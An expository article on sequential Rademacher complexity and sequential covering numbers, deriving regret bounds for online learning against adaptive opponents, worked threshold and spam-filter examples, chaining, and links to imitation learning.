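# Sequential Rademacher and Covering Complexity: Error Bounds for Online and Imitation Learning

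## Learning when each example may depend on the past

Learning theory, a branch of statistics and computer science, studies how well a rule learned from old data will do on new data. Its classical results assume that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but much data doesn't fit this assumption. Tomorrow's electricity demand depends on today's, a spammer rewrites messages after finding out which ones got past the filter, and how a self-driving car steers now determines which stretch of road it must handle next.

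Sequential Rademacher complexity and sequential covering numbers measure, for data of this kind, the richness of a *function class*, the set F of predictors whose best member the learner is compared with. Richness matters because a large enough set always contains some predictor that fits the past by chance. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, proposed the two measures as counterparts of classical ones, replacing a fixed list of examples with a binary tree of possible futures. The measures give bounds on the error of online prediction, on averages along a dependent series and, less directly, on the error of policies learned by copying an expert.

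### Independent examples

In the classical setting, the learner receives a training set Z₁,…,Zₙ. Each example Zₜ is a pair (Xₜ, Yₜ) of an input and an outcome, such as a patient's gene-expression profile and whether the patient has diabetes. A loss ℓ(f, Z) measures how badly the predictor f does on the example Z. Common choices are the indicator loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one), the absolute loss |f(X) − Y| and the squared loss (f(X) − Y)². Rakhlin and Sridharan (2012), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Sequential Prediction*, identify two strong assumptions behind this setting: the examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and that distribution is unchanged when the learner is tested.

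Two averages then matter, the test error and the training error:

L(f) = E ℓ(f, Z)  and  L̂(f) = (1/n) Σₜ ℓ(f, Zₜ).

For one predictor, fixed in advance, L̂(f) misses L(f) by something of order 1/√n, like any average of independent terms. But the learner does not fix its predictor in advance. It picks f̂ because f̂ did well on this particular training set, and some of that success may be luck. The safe course is to bound the worst gap anywhere in the class:

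E[L(f̂) − L̂(f̂)] ≤ E sup_{f∈F} [L(f) − L̂(f)],

where "sup" means the largest value over all f in F.

Rademacher complexity turns this gap into a question about fitting noise. Let ε₁,…,εₙ be fair coin tosses with values +1 and −1. On a fixed sample x₁,…,xₙ, the classical Rademacher complexity of F is

R(F; x₁,…,xₙ) = E sup_{f∈F} (1/n) Σₜ εₜ f(xₜ),

with the average taken over the signs alone. A class with one member scores 0, since a fixed function has no correlation with coin tosses. A class of 0/1 predictors that can produce every pattern on the sample scores 1/2: whatever the tosses, it contains a function equal to 1 exactly at the pluses, and on average half the signs are pluses. For yes-or-no predictors, then, the scale runs from 0 to 1/2.

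The link between fitting noise and the training–test gap is an argument called symmetrisation, which Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014), in *Statistical Learning and Sequential Prediction*, set out step by step. Imagine a second "ghost" sample Z′₁,…,Z′ₙ from the same distribution, and write L(f) as the expected average loss on it. The gap is then at most

E sup_{f∈F} (1/n) Σₜ [ℓ(f, Z′ₜ) − ℓ(f, Zₜ)].

Now exchange Z₃ with Z′₃. Both are independent draws from the same distribution, so the expectation stays the same, although the third difference has changed sign. The same goes for any combination of exchanges. One may therefore toss a coin for every t and put εₜ in front of the t-th difference. Treating the two halves of each difference separately gives

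E sup_{f∈F} [L(f) − L̂(f)] ≤ 2 E R(ℓ∘F; Z₁,…,Zₙ),

where ℓ∘F is the set of functions that send Z to ℓ(f, Z). For 0/1 predictors under the indicator loss, F itself can stand in for ℓ∘F, because a label does no more than flip a coin that was fair anyway. The tool remains standard for independent data: *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) rests its general theorem on a localised version, which takes in only functions within a given radius.

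How does one compute R for an infinite class? Only the values at the sample points count, so each predictor amounts to a vector (f(x₁),…,f(xₙ)), and a finite list of vectors may come close to all of them. A set V of vectors is an *α-cover* if for every f in F there is a v in V with

((1/n) Σₜ |f(xₜ) − vₜ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ α.

(For p = ∞ the requirement is that every coordinate be within α.) The covering number N_p(α) is the size of the smallest α-cover. For functions with values between −1 and 1,

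R(F; x₁,…,xₙ) ≤ α + √(2 log N₁(α) / n).

The α term is the error from rounding each predictor to its neighbour in V, and the square-root term comes from searching a finite list. The square-root term can be small even when F is infinite. For example, threshold rules on the line, f(x) = 1 if x ≥ θ and 0 otherwise, produce only n + 1 different vectors on n distinct points, so with n = 100 and α = 0 the bound is about 0.30. An exact count gives 0.075, so the bound holds but is rather loose. Restricting a real-valued class can also make its cover much smaller. With no restriction on the functions, a cover that discretises every value needs about (2/α)ⁿ vectors, while n^(2/α) are enough for functions that never decrease. At n = 100 and α = 1/2, these sizes are about 10⁶⁰ and 10⁸.

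### Where independence enters

Symmetrisation needs independence when it exchanges examples. Suppose that Z₁ is a fair coin and Z₂ always repeats Z₁. If we exchange Z₁ with an independent copy Z′₁, the second entry differs from the first half the time, giving a sequence that the process never produces. In general, an exchange at round t changes the history on which every later example depends. Rakhlin and Sridharan compare this difficulty to Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity*, whose characters change the future by travelling into the past and altering it.

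How much difficulty this causes depends on where the dependence comes from. If a time series is stationary and its memory fades (a "mixing" condition), examples far apart in time are nearly independent, and the theory largely resembles the classical one, as *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (Dawid and Tewari, 2022) describes. A series with long memory lacks this near-independence. An opponent is harder still to handle, because the spammer can aim the next message at whatever weakness the filter has just shown, and there may be no distribution behind the sequence.

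Even without an adversary, the learner's own actions can make later examples depend on the past. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) gives a small example in which the learner's current prediction determines the distribution of later labels. The usual argument for such bounds pairs each training example with a ghost example and uses a coin flip to decide which of the two the learner receives. If an early coin flip is changed while all the pairs are held fixed, the pairs no longer have the right joint distribution, because the later labels were drawn from a distribution determined by a different prediction. The paper instead compares the two examples in each pair one round at a time, conditional on the learner's actual history.

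### The online protocol

A crude way to allow for every kind of dependence is to assume the worst case. Online learning does this by treating prediction as a game of n rounds between a learner and an opponent who remembers every earlier round. Round t goes as follows.

1. The opponent shows an input xₜ, which may depend on all earlier rounds.
2. The learner picks a probability distribution qₜ over predictions.
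3. The opponent picks the outcome yₜ. The opponent may know qₜ but does not know which prediction the learner will draw from it.
4. The learner draws ŷₜ from qₜ and suffers the loss ℓ(ŷₜ, yₜ), and both sides see ŷₜ and yₜ.

Low total loss is too much to ask here. If the opponent tosses a coin for every label, any learner is wrong half the time. The usual goal is therefore low *regret*, the learner's average loss minus that of the best single predictor in F on the same sequence:

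Regₙ = (1/n) Σₜ ℓ(ŷₜ, yₜ) − inf_{f∈F} (1/n) Σₜ ℓ(f(xₜ), yₜ),

where "inf" means the smallest value over F. Some authors, Rakhlin and colleagues in the 2010 paper among them, leave out the 1/n and ask for regret that grows more slowly than n, which is the same requirement.

The learner's randomness is essential. Suppose F contains only two predictors, "always 0" and "always 1", and the learner predicts the majority of past labels, with ties going to 1. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … the learner is wrong in every round, while each constant predictor is wrong about half the time, so the learner's regret per round stays near 1/2 however long the game lasts. Every other deterministic rule fails in the same way, because an opponent who can work out the next prediction can pick the opposite label.

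*Minimax regret* is the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee against every opponent:

Vₙ(F) = sup_{x₁} inf_{q₁} sup_{y₁} E_{ŷ₁} … sup_{xₙ} inf_{qₙ} sup_{yₙ} E_{ŷₙ} [Regₙ].

The formula, read from left to right, gives the order of play. A class is *online learnable* if Vₙ(F) falls to zero or below as n grows. The value can in principle be negative because the learner here is improper, meaning that its predictions need not match any one member of F. A proper learner must play a member of F each time. A guarantee of small regret holds for all sequences, with no assumptions that could fail, but it is of little use on a sequence that every member of F predicts badly.

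A good online learner can also be used on independent data, through *online-to-batch conversion*. The conversion runs the learner once through a training set of independent examples and outputs the average f̄ of the predictors f₁,…,fₙ used along the way. Because the learner chose fₜ before Zₜ arrived, the loss of fₜ on Zₜ is an unbiased estimate of its test error. Rakhlin and Sridharan give a short proof that, if the loss is convex and F is a convex set, the expected test error of f̄ exceeds the lowest test error in F by at most the expected regret bound. Without convexity, one can output one of the fₜ at random instead. Prediction against an opponent is therefore at least as hard as learning from independent examples, and for some classes it is much harder.

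### Trees in place of samples

With dependent data there is no longer a single test error to compare with, since each round has its own distribution given the past. The natural substitute compares f(Zₜ) with its conditional expectation:

Dₜ(f) = E[f(Zₜ) | Z₁,…,Zₜ₋₁] − f(Zₜ).

Dₜ(f) averages zero given everything observed so far, which makes it a *martingale difference*. The standard example is a gambler's winnings on one toss of a fair coin, where the size of the bet may depend on earlier tosses. Rakhlin and Sridharan describe a player who starts with one unit of money and always stakes half the current fortune. The first stake is 0.5, and the second is 0.75 after a win or 0.25 after a loss. The stakes for all possible sequences of tosses form a binary tree with a number at each node.

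In general, a *tree* x of depth n is a complete binary tree with an example at each node. The functions x₁, x₂(ε₁), …, xₙ(ε₁,…,εₙ₋₁) label the nodes, so the signs of the first t − 1 coin tosses determine the example at step t. A tree of depth 10 has 1,023 nodes, and each path visits 10 of them. In the game, a tree is an opponent's complete plan, which specifies the next example for every history of coin tosses.

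*Sequential Rademacher complexity* is the classical formula with a tree where the sample used to be:

R_seq(F; x) = E sup_{f∈F} (1/n) Σₜ εₜ f(xₜ(ε₁,…,εₜ₋₁)),

R_seq(F) = sup_x R_seq(F; x).

The signs now supply the noise to which the class is fitted and also determine the path through the tree. Since xₜ is fixed before εₜ is drawn, the noise in each round is still independent of the example. If all nodes at the same level carry the same example, the tree reduces to an ordinary sample and the formula to the classical one. Hence R_seq(F) is at least the classical complexity on the worst sample of n points.

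Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2013), in *Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers*, proved that for every joint distribution of Z₁,…,Zₙ, however tangled,

E sup_{f∈F} (1/n) Σₜ Dₜ(f) ≤ 2 R_seq(F).

For the worst distribution, this bound is tight up to a constant factor and an additive term of order 1/√n. Binary trees are enough, which is a little surprising because the examples may take any number of values and depend on the past in any way. Minimax regret satisfies a similar bound, Vₙ(F) ≤ 2 R_seq(ℓ∘F), proved in the next section.

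Rakhlin and colleagues state in the 2010 paper that the argument for the regret bound is non-constructive, meaning that it proves a good learner exists but does not supply one. This limitation remains in recent work. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) uses the same definition to test which classes are learnable online. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) uses a regret bound of this type, tight up to a constant, for general classes of predictors, and notes that the underlying argument is computationally inefficient and that explicit learners are available only in particular cases.

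Covers carry over to trees too, with one twist. A set V of number-valued trees is a *sequential α-cover* of F on the tree x if

for every f in F and every path ε, there is a v in V with ((1/n) Σₜ |f(xₜ(ε)) − vₜ(ε)|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ α.

The sequential covering number N_p(α, F, x) is the size of the smallest such set, and its logarithm is the *sequential entropy*. N_p(α, F, n) is the largest covering number over all trees of depth n. Because v is chosen after the path, the same predictor may have different covering trees on different paths.

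An example from the 2013 paper by Rakhlin and colleagues shows how much smaller this can make a cover. Take a tree of depth 10 with a different example at every node, and let F consist of 512 functions, each equal to 1 at one of the 512 nodes on the last level and 0 everywhere else. These functions all differ on the tree as a whole, so a cover that had to match each of them everywhere would need 512 members. But a single path meets only one node on the last level, so along that path each function is either 0 throughout or 0 until a final 1. Two trees therefore suffice, one with 0 at every node and one with 1 at every node on the last level and 0 elsewhere. The smaller count is the right one because sequential Rademacher complexity depends only on the functions' values along one path at a time.

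### Thresholds at depth two

Two examples are enough to show how a tree differs from a sample. The rules are again thresholds, f(x) = 1 if x ≥ θ. The fixed sample is {1/2, 3/4}. The tree has 1/2 at the root, then 1/4 after a plus and 3/4 after a minus. For each pair of signs, the table gives the largest value of (ε₁f(x₁) + ε₂f(x₂))/2 and a threshold that attains it.

| Signs | Best value on the sample | Inputs met in the tree | Best value in the tree |
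|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1 (θ ≤ 1/2) | 1/2, 1/4 | 1 (θ ≤ 1/4) |
| +, − | 0 (θ > 3/4) | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2 (1/4 < θ ≤ 1/2) |
| −, + | 1/2 (1/2 < θ ≤ 3/4) | 1/2, 3/4 | 1/2 (1/2 < θ ≤ 3/4) |
| −, − | 0 (θ > 3/4) | 1/2, 3/4 | 0 (θ > 3/4) |
| Average | 0.375 | | 0.5 |

The difference comes from the second row. To match plus-then-minus on the sample, a rule would have to answer 1 at 1/2 and 0 at 3/4. No threshold can do this, because a threshold that answers 1 at one point also answers 1 at every point to its right. In the tree, a plus at 1/2 leads left to 1/4, where a threshold can still answer either 0 or 1. The value 0.5 is the highest possible for 0/1 predictors, so on this tree the thresholds fit random signs as well as the set of all possible functions would.

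The tree is also harder to cover than the sample. At tolerance zero, the sample needs three vectors, (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1), while the tree needs four covering trees. Two must have a 1 at the root, to allow for both answers at 1/4, and two must have a 0 there, to allow for both answers at 3/4.

For this small game, the two complexities are the exact minimax regrets under the indicator loss. Suppose first that the learner knows the inputs will be 1/2 and then 3/4. Its best strategy is to answer 1 at 1/2 with probability 1/4. If the true label is 1, it should then answer 1 at 3/4, and otherwise it should toss a fair coin. Its expected regret is 0.375 for each of the four possible pairs of labels, and no learner can do better against an opponent who labels at random. Now suppose the opponent chooses inputs by following the tree, treating label 1 as plus and label 0 as minus. If the labels are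 random, any learner is wrong half the time on average, but some threshold always fits them perfectly, so the expected regret is 0.5. The learner can guarantee an expected regret no higher than this by guessing at random.

The extra 0.125 comes from the learner not knowing the next input, since the labels were just as adversarial before. *Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression* (2025) applies this more generally. When the learner sees the inputs in advance and only the outcomes are adversarial, classical Rademacher complexity bounds the regret, and the tree is no longer needed. This helps with classes such as functions of bounded variation (those whose total rise and fall has a fixed limit), because their classical dimension is finite at every scale but their sequential dimension is not. The same is true of thresholds, whose sequential dimension is infinite because the halving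 in the tree above can continue to any depth.

### Imitating an expert

Imitation learning is the problem of learning to act from an expert's example. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) models it as episodes of H steps. At step h, the system is in a state sₕ, such as a car's position and speed, and the agent takes an action aₕ. The next state is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on both. A *policy* π maps each state to an action or to a distribution over actions. The expected total reward of an episode under π is J(π), the expert's policy is π⋆, and the learned policy is π̂. The *imitation gap* is J(π⋆) − J(π̂). The learner sees states and the expert's actions but no rewards, and the expert's policy need not be optimal.

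Since actions affect states, a learned policy changes the states that it will have to handle. An expert driver keeps to the middle of the road, so recordings of the expert contain few moments at the edge. A policy that copies the expert slightly wrongly may drift to the edge, where it has hardly any examples to go by, and err again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put this in terms of d_π, the average distribution of states over an episode under π. Ordinary supervised training on recordings makes the first of the following quantities small, and performance depends on the second:

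E_{s∼d_{π⋆}} ℓ(s, π)  and  E_{s∼d_π} ℓ(s, π),

where ℓ(s, π) measures the disagreement with the expert in state s. In the second quantity π appears twice, as the policy under test and as the source of the test.

The recorded episodes may well be independent of one another, although the steps within each are not. The other classical assumption, that test data come from the same distribution as the training data, fails first. Ross and colleagues reduce the problem to the online protocol by treating a batch of episodes as a single round, in which the learner commits to a policy and the states that policy visits determine the loss.

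## A finite set of predictors, and the extension to infinite sets

Suppose that a mail provider has 1,000 spam filters and 10,000 messages to classify, many of them from spammers who react to what gets through. The provider wants to make few more mistakes than the filter that turns out to be best. For a finite class like this, with losses between −1 and 1, the theory comes down to three inequalities:

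minimax regret ≤ largest expected deviation ≤ 2 R_seq(ℓ∘F) ≤ 2 √(2 ln|F| / n).

Here |F| is the number of predictors and ln is the natural logarithm. The deviation is the average of the martingale differences Dₜ (conditional expectation minus observed value) for the predictor that makes this average largest. The middle inequality comes first below because it holds for any dependent data, with or without a game. Only the last inequality requires F to be finite, and covers extend it to infinite classes.

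### A second draw from the same history

The previous section stated this inequality without proof. For every joint distribution of Z₁,…,Zₙ,

E sup_{f∈F} (1/n) Σₜ Dₜ(f) ≤ 2 R_seq(F).

The classical exchange with an independent ghost sample fails on dependent data. Rakhlin and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the ghost examples differently and working backwards from the last round.

Given Z₁,…,Zₜ₋₁, let Z′ₜ be a second, independent draw from the conditional distribution of Zₜ. The process continues from Zₜ and does not use Z′ₜ. In the earlier example, Z₁ is a fair coin toss and Z₂ repeats it. Z′₂ is drawn given the real Z₁, which determines Z₂, so Z′₂ equals Z₂ and round 2 rightly contributes nothing to the sum. A wholly separate ghost sample would repeat its own first toss instead, so its second value could differ from Z₂.

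The conditional expectation of f(Zₜ) is also that of f(Z′ₜ). Moving this expectation outside the supremum can only increase the total, so

E sup_f Σₜ Dₜ(f) ≤ E sup_f Σₜ [f(Z′ₜ) − f(Zₜ)].

Given the earlier rounds, Zₙ and Z′ₙ are independent and have the same distribution, and no later example depends on either because round n is the last. Exchanging them therefore reverses the sign of the last difference without changing the expectation. Averaging over the two signs also leaves the expectation unchanged, so we can multiply the last difference by a fair random sign εₙ.

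The same exchange in round n − 1 would still fail, because Zₙ₋₁ influences the distribution of Zₙ. So before stepping back, the proof replaces the random pair in round n with the worst fixed pair:

E sup_{zₙ,z′ₙ} E_{εₙ} sup_f { Σ_{t<n} [f(Z′ₜ) − f(Zₜ)] + εₙ [f(z′ₙ) − f(zₙ)] }.

An average is never more than a maximum, so the expression can only have grown. What remains depends on Zₙ₋₁ and Z′ₙ₋₁ only through the difference f(Z′ₙ₋₁) − f(Zₙ₋₁), and the exchange in round n − 1 is now legitimate. Repeating the two moves down to round 1 gives

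sup_{z₁,z′₁} E_{ε₁} … sup_{zₙ,z′ₙ} E_{εₙ} sup_f Σₜ εₜ [f(z′ₜ) − f(zₜ)].

At this point the data are no longer random, but the bound is still useful because each pair is fixed before its sign is drawn. Suppose the class contains a single function f, which takes the values −1 and 1. With the pair fixed first, the sign averages to zero and the expression is 0, which is correct for a class of one. If the maximum were taken after the sign was drawn, the pair could always be chosen to agree with the sign, and the expression would be 2 in every round.

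Treating f(z′ₜ) and f(zₜ) separately costs a factor of 2 and leaves

2 sup_{z₁} E_{ε₁} sup_{z₂} E_{ε₂} … sup_{zₙ} E_{εₙ} sup_f Σₜ εₜ f(zₜ).

The choice of z₁ comes before all the coin tosses. The choice of z₂ comes after ε₁, so there is one best z₂ for a plus and another for a minus, then a best z₃ for each of the four outcomes of the first two tosses, and so on. A complete set of choices is therefore a binary tree with an example at each node, and the expression equals 2n R_seq(F). Binary trees are enough however many values the examples can take, because once the worst pairs have replaced the random draws, each choice can depend only on the earlier coin tosses.

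A converse construction shows that the bound is not wasteful. Take any tree and fix one reference example z̄. In each round a coin toss decides whether the process produces the tree's example or z̄. The conditional expectation is then halfway between the two values, so Dₜ(f) is ½[f(zₜ) − f(z̄)] with a random sign. From this Rakhlin and colleagues deduce that some distribution has an expected deviation of at least, or arbitrarily close to,

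½ [R_seq(F) − B/(2√n)],

where B measures how far the predictors disagree at the example on which they disagree least. For functions between −1 and 1, B is at most 2, so with 10,000 rounds the correction inside the brackets is at most 0.01.

### Swapping the order of play

Regret involves a learner, which the discussion so far has not. The minimax theorem of game theory provides the link. Suppose that in a single round the opponent picks a label, 0 or 1, and the learner must guess it. If both must choose a definite label, whoever announces first always loses. If both announce probability distributions instead, the order doesn't matter, because whoever goes first can announce fifty-fifty, and the learner is then wrong half the time on average whatever the other side does.

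The theorem extends this to much more general games, but not to all. If two players each name a whole number and the larger one wins, going second is a decisive advantage even if the opponent randomises. Rakhlin and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the learner's set of distributions to be compact in a suitable sense and the loss to be continuous (a one-sided form of continuity is enough). These conditions are easy to meet in the online protocol because the learner sees xₜ before predicting, so each swap involves only a prediction and an outcome, both from a bounded set.

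Apply the swap to every round, starting from the last. In the new game the opponent announces the distribution pₜ of the next outcome, and the learner predicts with that knowledge. The minimax regret is the same as before, so n Vₙ(F) is the largest value that an opponent can give to

E [ Σₜ inf_ŷ E_{y∼pₜ} ℓ(ŷ, y) − inf_f Σₜ ℓ(f(xₜ), yₜ) ].

The learner's part splits into separate rounds because ŷₜ affects only the loss in round t and does not appear in the benchmark.

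A learner who knows pₜ has many possible replies, and one of them is to copy f(xₜ) for some f in F. The best reply is at least as good as that, so for every f,

inf_ŷ E_{y∼pₜ} ℓ(ŷ, y) ≤ E_{y∼pₜ} ℓ(f(xₜ), y).

Now use this inequality for the f that does best on the whole sequence. No learner could copy that f in practice, since nobody can identify it until the game is over, but the inequality holds for all f at once and so we may pick f afterwards. The expression in square brackets is then at most

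sup_f Σₜ { E_{y∼pₜ} ℓ(f(xₜ), y) − ℓ(f(xₜ), yₜ) }.

Each term in braces is the expected loss of f minus its actual loss, which is a martingale difference. The previous subsection bounds the supremum of the sum of these terms, so Vₙ(F) ≤ 2 R_seq(ℓ∘F).

These steps show why the argument is non-constructive. Its learner replies to pₜ, which a real opponent never reveals. Symmetrisation then removes even the opponent's strategy from the formula and leaves only a tree and some coin tosses. One could in principle solve the original game backwards from round n, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially. For decision trees of limited depth, Rakhlin and colleagues obtain a regret bound this way and say that it is unclear whether any computationally feasible method exists. (Later work derives explicit algorithms from the same argument for some classes.)

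### Removing the loss, and a matching lower bound

The bound so far involves the complexity of ℓ∘F, which mixes the predictors with the labels. For the indicator loss one can remove the labels exactly, as with independent data. If a and b are each 0 or 1, the loss for predicting a when the label is b equals a(1 − 2b) + b. On a tree that supplies both inputs and labels, the sum to maximise becomes

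Σₜ εₜ (1 − 2yₜ) f(xₜ) + Σₜ εₜ yₜ.

The second sum does not involve f and has mean zero. In the first, 1 − 2yₜ is either 1 or −1 and is fixed before εₜ is drawn, so εₜ(1 − 2yₜ) is also a fair random sign, whatever the earlier signs were. But the signs also determine the path through the tree, so reversing one sends the path down the wrong branch. Rakhlin and Sridharan correct for this by swapping the left and right branches wherever 1 − 2yₜ is −1. Since R_seq(F) is a maximum over all trees, the swaps do not change it, and R_seq(ℓ∘F) = R_seq(F).

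For a convex loss whose slope with respect to the prediction is at most L in absolute value, Rakhlin and colleagues prove Vₙ(F) ≤ 2L R_seq(F). Their proof first replaces the difference in loss between ŷₜ and f(xₜ) with a slope times ŷₜ − f(xₜ), then introduces random signs. This order avoids their general rule for removing a loss after symmetrisation, which would multiply the bound by an extra factor of order (ln n)^{3/2}.

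In two settings there is also a lower bound of the same size:

R_seq(F) ≤ Vₙ(F) ≤ 2 R_seq(F).

The two losses are the absolute loss |ŷ − y|, with predictors and labels between −1 and 1, and the indicator loss, with labels 0 and 1 and a learner who may randomise.

For the absolute loss, the lower bound needs only the previous section's opponent, who labels at random and lets the labels choose the path through a tree of inputs. The labels are now −1 and 1. For such labels, |ŷ − y| = 1 − yŷ, so the learner's expected loss is 1 in every round whatever it predicts. The best predictor's average loss is

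1 − sup_f (1/n) Σₜ yₜ f(xₜ).

The expected regret is the learner's expected loss minus the expected loss of the best predictor in F, chosen in hindsight. This difference is exactly R_seq(F; x), and the opponent can choose the tree x that makes it largest. With the indicator loss, the learner is wrong half the time against the same opponent, and the expected regret is again R_seq(F; x).

So under either loss, a class is online learnable exactly when R_seq(F) tends to zero. The lower bound relies on an opponent who may label at random, so it doesn't apply if, for example, some member of F must be right every time. It also doesn't carry over to squared loss, where a predictor that matches the random signs incurs an additional f(xₜ)² in every round.

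The remaining factor of 2 is not always needed. In the depth-two threshold game of the previous section, the regret equaled the complexity, which is the lower end of the range. Rakhlin and colleagues attribute the factor to their use of a general theorem, and note that it is unnecessary for binary labels when each expert's prediction depends only on the round number.

### One thousand predictors, ten thousand rounds

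The last of the three inequalities needs a bound on R_seq for a finite class of functions with values between −1 and 1. Fix a tree x and write S(f) = Σₜ εₜ f(xₜ(ε)). For any λ > 0,

exp(λ E max_f S(f)) ≤ E max_f exp(λ S(f)) ≤ Σ_f E exp(λ S(f)).

The first step is Jensen's inequality for the exponential function, and the second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum.

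To bound E exp(λ S(f)) for a single f, take the last sign first. The earlier signs fix the last example, and with it the number a = f(xₙ). Averaging over εₙ gives

(e^{λa} + e^{−λa})/2 ≤ e^{λ²a²/2} ≤ e^{λ²/2}.

The same step for round n − 1, and so on back to the root, yields E exp(λ S(f)) ≤ e^{nλ²/2}. Summing over the class and taking logarithms,

E max_f S(f) ≤ ln|F|/λ + nλ/2.

The choice λ = √(2 ln|F|/n) makes the two terms equal. Dividing by n then gives

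R_seq(F) ≤ √(2 ln|F| / n).

With 1,000 predictors and 10,000 rounds, λ is about 0.037 and each term is about 186. The best predictor's sum is therefore at most about 372 on average, out of a possible 10,000, and the complexity is at most 0.037. This bound is fairly close for a rich class of that size. If the 1,000 predictors gave answers of −1 and 1 that looked like independent coin tosses, the complexity would be about 0.032. The bound grows slowly with the number of predictors, reaching only 0.053 for a million of them. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

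The filters answer 0 or 1, so subtracting ½ from every function makes all values ½ in absolute value. This leaves R_seq unchanged because the random signs average zero. The complexity of the class of filters is then at most 0.019, and the minimax regret is at most 0.037. So some strategy makes at most about 372 more mistakes, in expectation, than the best of the 1,000 filters, however the spammers adapt.

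For a finite class, the exponential weights algorithm is an explicit strategy with half the regret bound that the general theory gives. It starts with equal weights on all predictors. In each round it draws a predictor at random in proportion to the weights and follows its prediction. It then multiplies every predictor's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η = √(8 ln|F|/n). In the example η is 0.074, so each mistake reduces a filter's weight by about 7%. The expected regret is at most √(ln|F|/(2n)), which is about 0.019 here, or 186 extra mistakes.

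If one filter is known to be perfect, a much stronger guarantee is possible. The *halving algorithm* follows the majority of the filters that have made no mistakes so far. Each mistake by the majority eliminates at least half of these filters. With 1,000 filters at the start, the algorithm therefore makes at most nine mistakes, however many messages arrive.

Rakhlin and Sridharan also bound the deviation of a finite class, such as one of 1,000 predictors, without symmetrisation. They apply the exponential argument to Dₜ(f) in place of εₜ f(xₜ) and again get 2√(2 ln|F|/n). Random signs become useful when F is infinite and a finite list has to approximate it. Suppose 100 evenly spaced thresholds represent all thresholds between 0 and 1. If every input falls between two neighbouring thresholds in the list, each listed rule gives every input the same answer, but an omitted threshold that lies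 between two inputs gives them different answers. A good list therefore depends on where the data fall, which nobody knows in advance. A fixed tree avoids this difficulty because only the values at its nodes matter.

### Why the cover consists of trees

To apply the finite bound on a fixed tree, one can count the different patterns that F produces on it. This works well for independent data, but on trees the count can be too large to be useful, even for very simple classes. For example, the class from the previous section whose members each equal 1 at a single last-level node produces 2ⁿ⁻¹ patterns on a tree of depth n. With that count, the bound √(2 ln|F|/n) approaches 1.18 as n grows, which is useless because the complexity of functions between −1 and 1 can't exceed 1.

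The two covering trees found there reduce the bound for n = 10 from 1.12 to √(2 ln 2/10), about 0.37. The true complexity is 0.05. The best predictor's total on a path is 1 if the last sign is a plus and 0 if it is a minus, so the average total is ½, which is divided by the ten rounds.

If the cover had to consist of members of F, it would need all 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them, even if the choice of covering element could depend on the path. This is because only one member equals 1 at any given last-level node, so no other member can replace it on the path to that node. The covering tree with 1s along its whole last level is not a member of F, but on each path it agrees with the member that equals 1 at the end of that path.

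Another reason to use trees is that a tree can have different numbers at two nodes with the same example, whereas a function must give the same answer at both. Rakhlin and Sridharan use this freedom to cover the infinite class of functions on [0, 1] that each equal 1 at a single point a and 0 elsewhere. They show that n + 1 covering trees are enough for any tree of depth n, even when examples repeat.

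We build the cover one level at a time. Suppose we have covers for the root's left and right subtrees. We pair their members so that each appears at least once, and join each pair under a root labelled 0. This covers every function that is 0 at the root. The one function that is 1 there needs one extra tree, labelled 1 wherever the root's example appears and 0 elsewhere. Two trees are enough at depth 1, and each further level adds one more. At n = 10,000 the complexity is therefore at most √(2 ln 10,001/10,000), or about 0.043, which is the same bound we would get for a finite class of 10,001 functions.

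Real-valued functions need a tolerance α. For each f and each path ε, let v[f, ε] be a tree in the cover that matches f within α on that path, and write f as the rounding error f − v[f, ε] plus v[f, ε]. The rounding error contributes at most α. The other part looks awkward at first, because v[f, ε] may depend on signs still to come, and the argument for a single predictor required each value to be fixed before its sign. The way out is to take the maximum over the entire cover. Every tree in it is a fixed object whose value at step t depends only on earlier signs, so the finite bound applies to the cover as a whole:

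R_seq(F; x) ≤ α + √(2 ln N₁(α, F, x) / n).

### Chaining over scales

This bound uses a single tolerance α, and reducing it shrinks the rounding error but requires a much larger cover. *Chaining* uses many tolerances at once. It starts with a rough approximation of each function, then makes a series of finer corrections. The fine corrections come from large sets, but they add little to the bound because each correction is small.

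The derivation needs a sharper form of the finite bound that takes account of size. For a finite set W of number-valued trees,

E max_{w∈W} Σₜ εₜ wₜ(ε) ≤ √(2 ln|W|) × max_{w,ε} √(Σₜ wₜ(ε)²).

The proof is as before, except that the sum of squares now varies from path to path. Rakhlin and colleagues handle this by tracking, at every node, the largest sum of squares that any continuation could still add.

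Let βⱼ = 2⁻ʲ, and for each j let Cⱼ be a smallest cover at tolerance βⱼ, with distance measured by root mean square along the path (p = 2). Write vʲ for the tree in Cⱼ that matches f on the path ε, and set v⁰ = 0. Then

f = (f − vᴺ) + (vᴺ − vᴺ⁻¹) + … + (v¹ − v⁰).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first bracket contributes at most β_N to the complexity. For the correction from level j − 1 to level j, both trees are close to f on the given path, so they are at most βⱼ + βⱼ₋₁ = 3βⱼ apart there. There are at most |Cⱼ|² possible pairs of trees.

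Trees cause a difficulty here that fixed samples do not. Two covering trees may be close on a path where both match the same f but far apart on another path, and the sharper bound depends on the worst path. Rakhlin and colleagues therefore keep a node's value in the difference tree only if the node lies on some path where both trees match the same f, and they set all other values to 0. This changes nothing on the paths where both trees match the same f. On any other path, the values agree with those of one of these paths up to some step and are 0 from then on, so the distance never exceeds 3βⱼ.

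The sharper finite bound now gives each correction a cost of at most

(1/n) × √(2 ln|Cⱼ|²) × 3βⱼ√n = 6βⱼ √(ln|Cⱼ| / n).

Adding up the costs and comparing the sum with an integral, whose lower limit α determines where to stop, gives the sequential version of Dudley's entropy integral:

R_seq(F; x) ≤ inf_α { 4α + (12/√n) ∫_α^1 √(ln N₂(δ, F, x)) dδ }.

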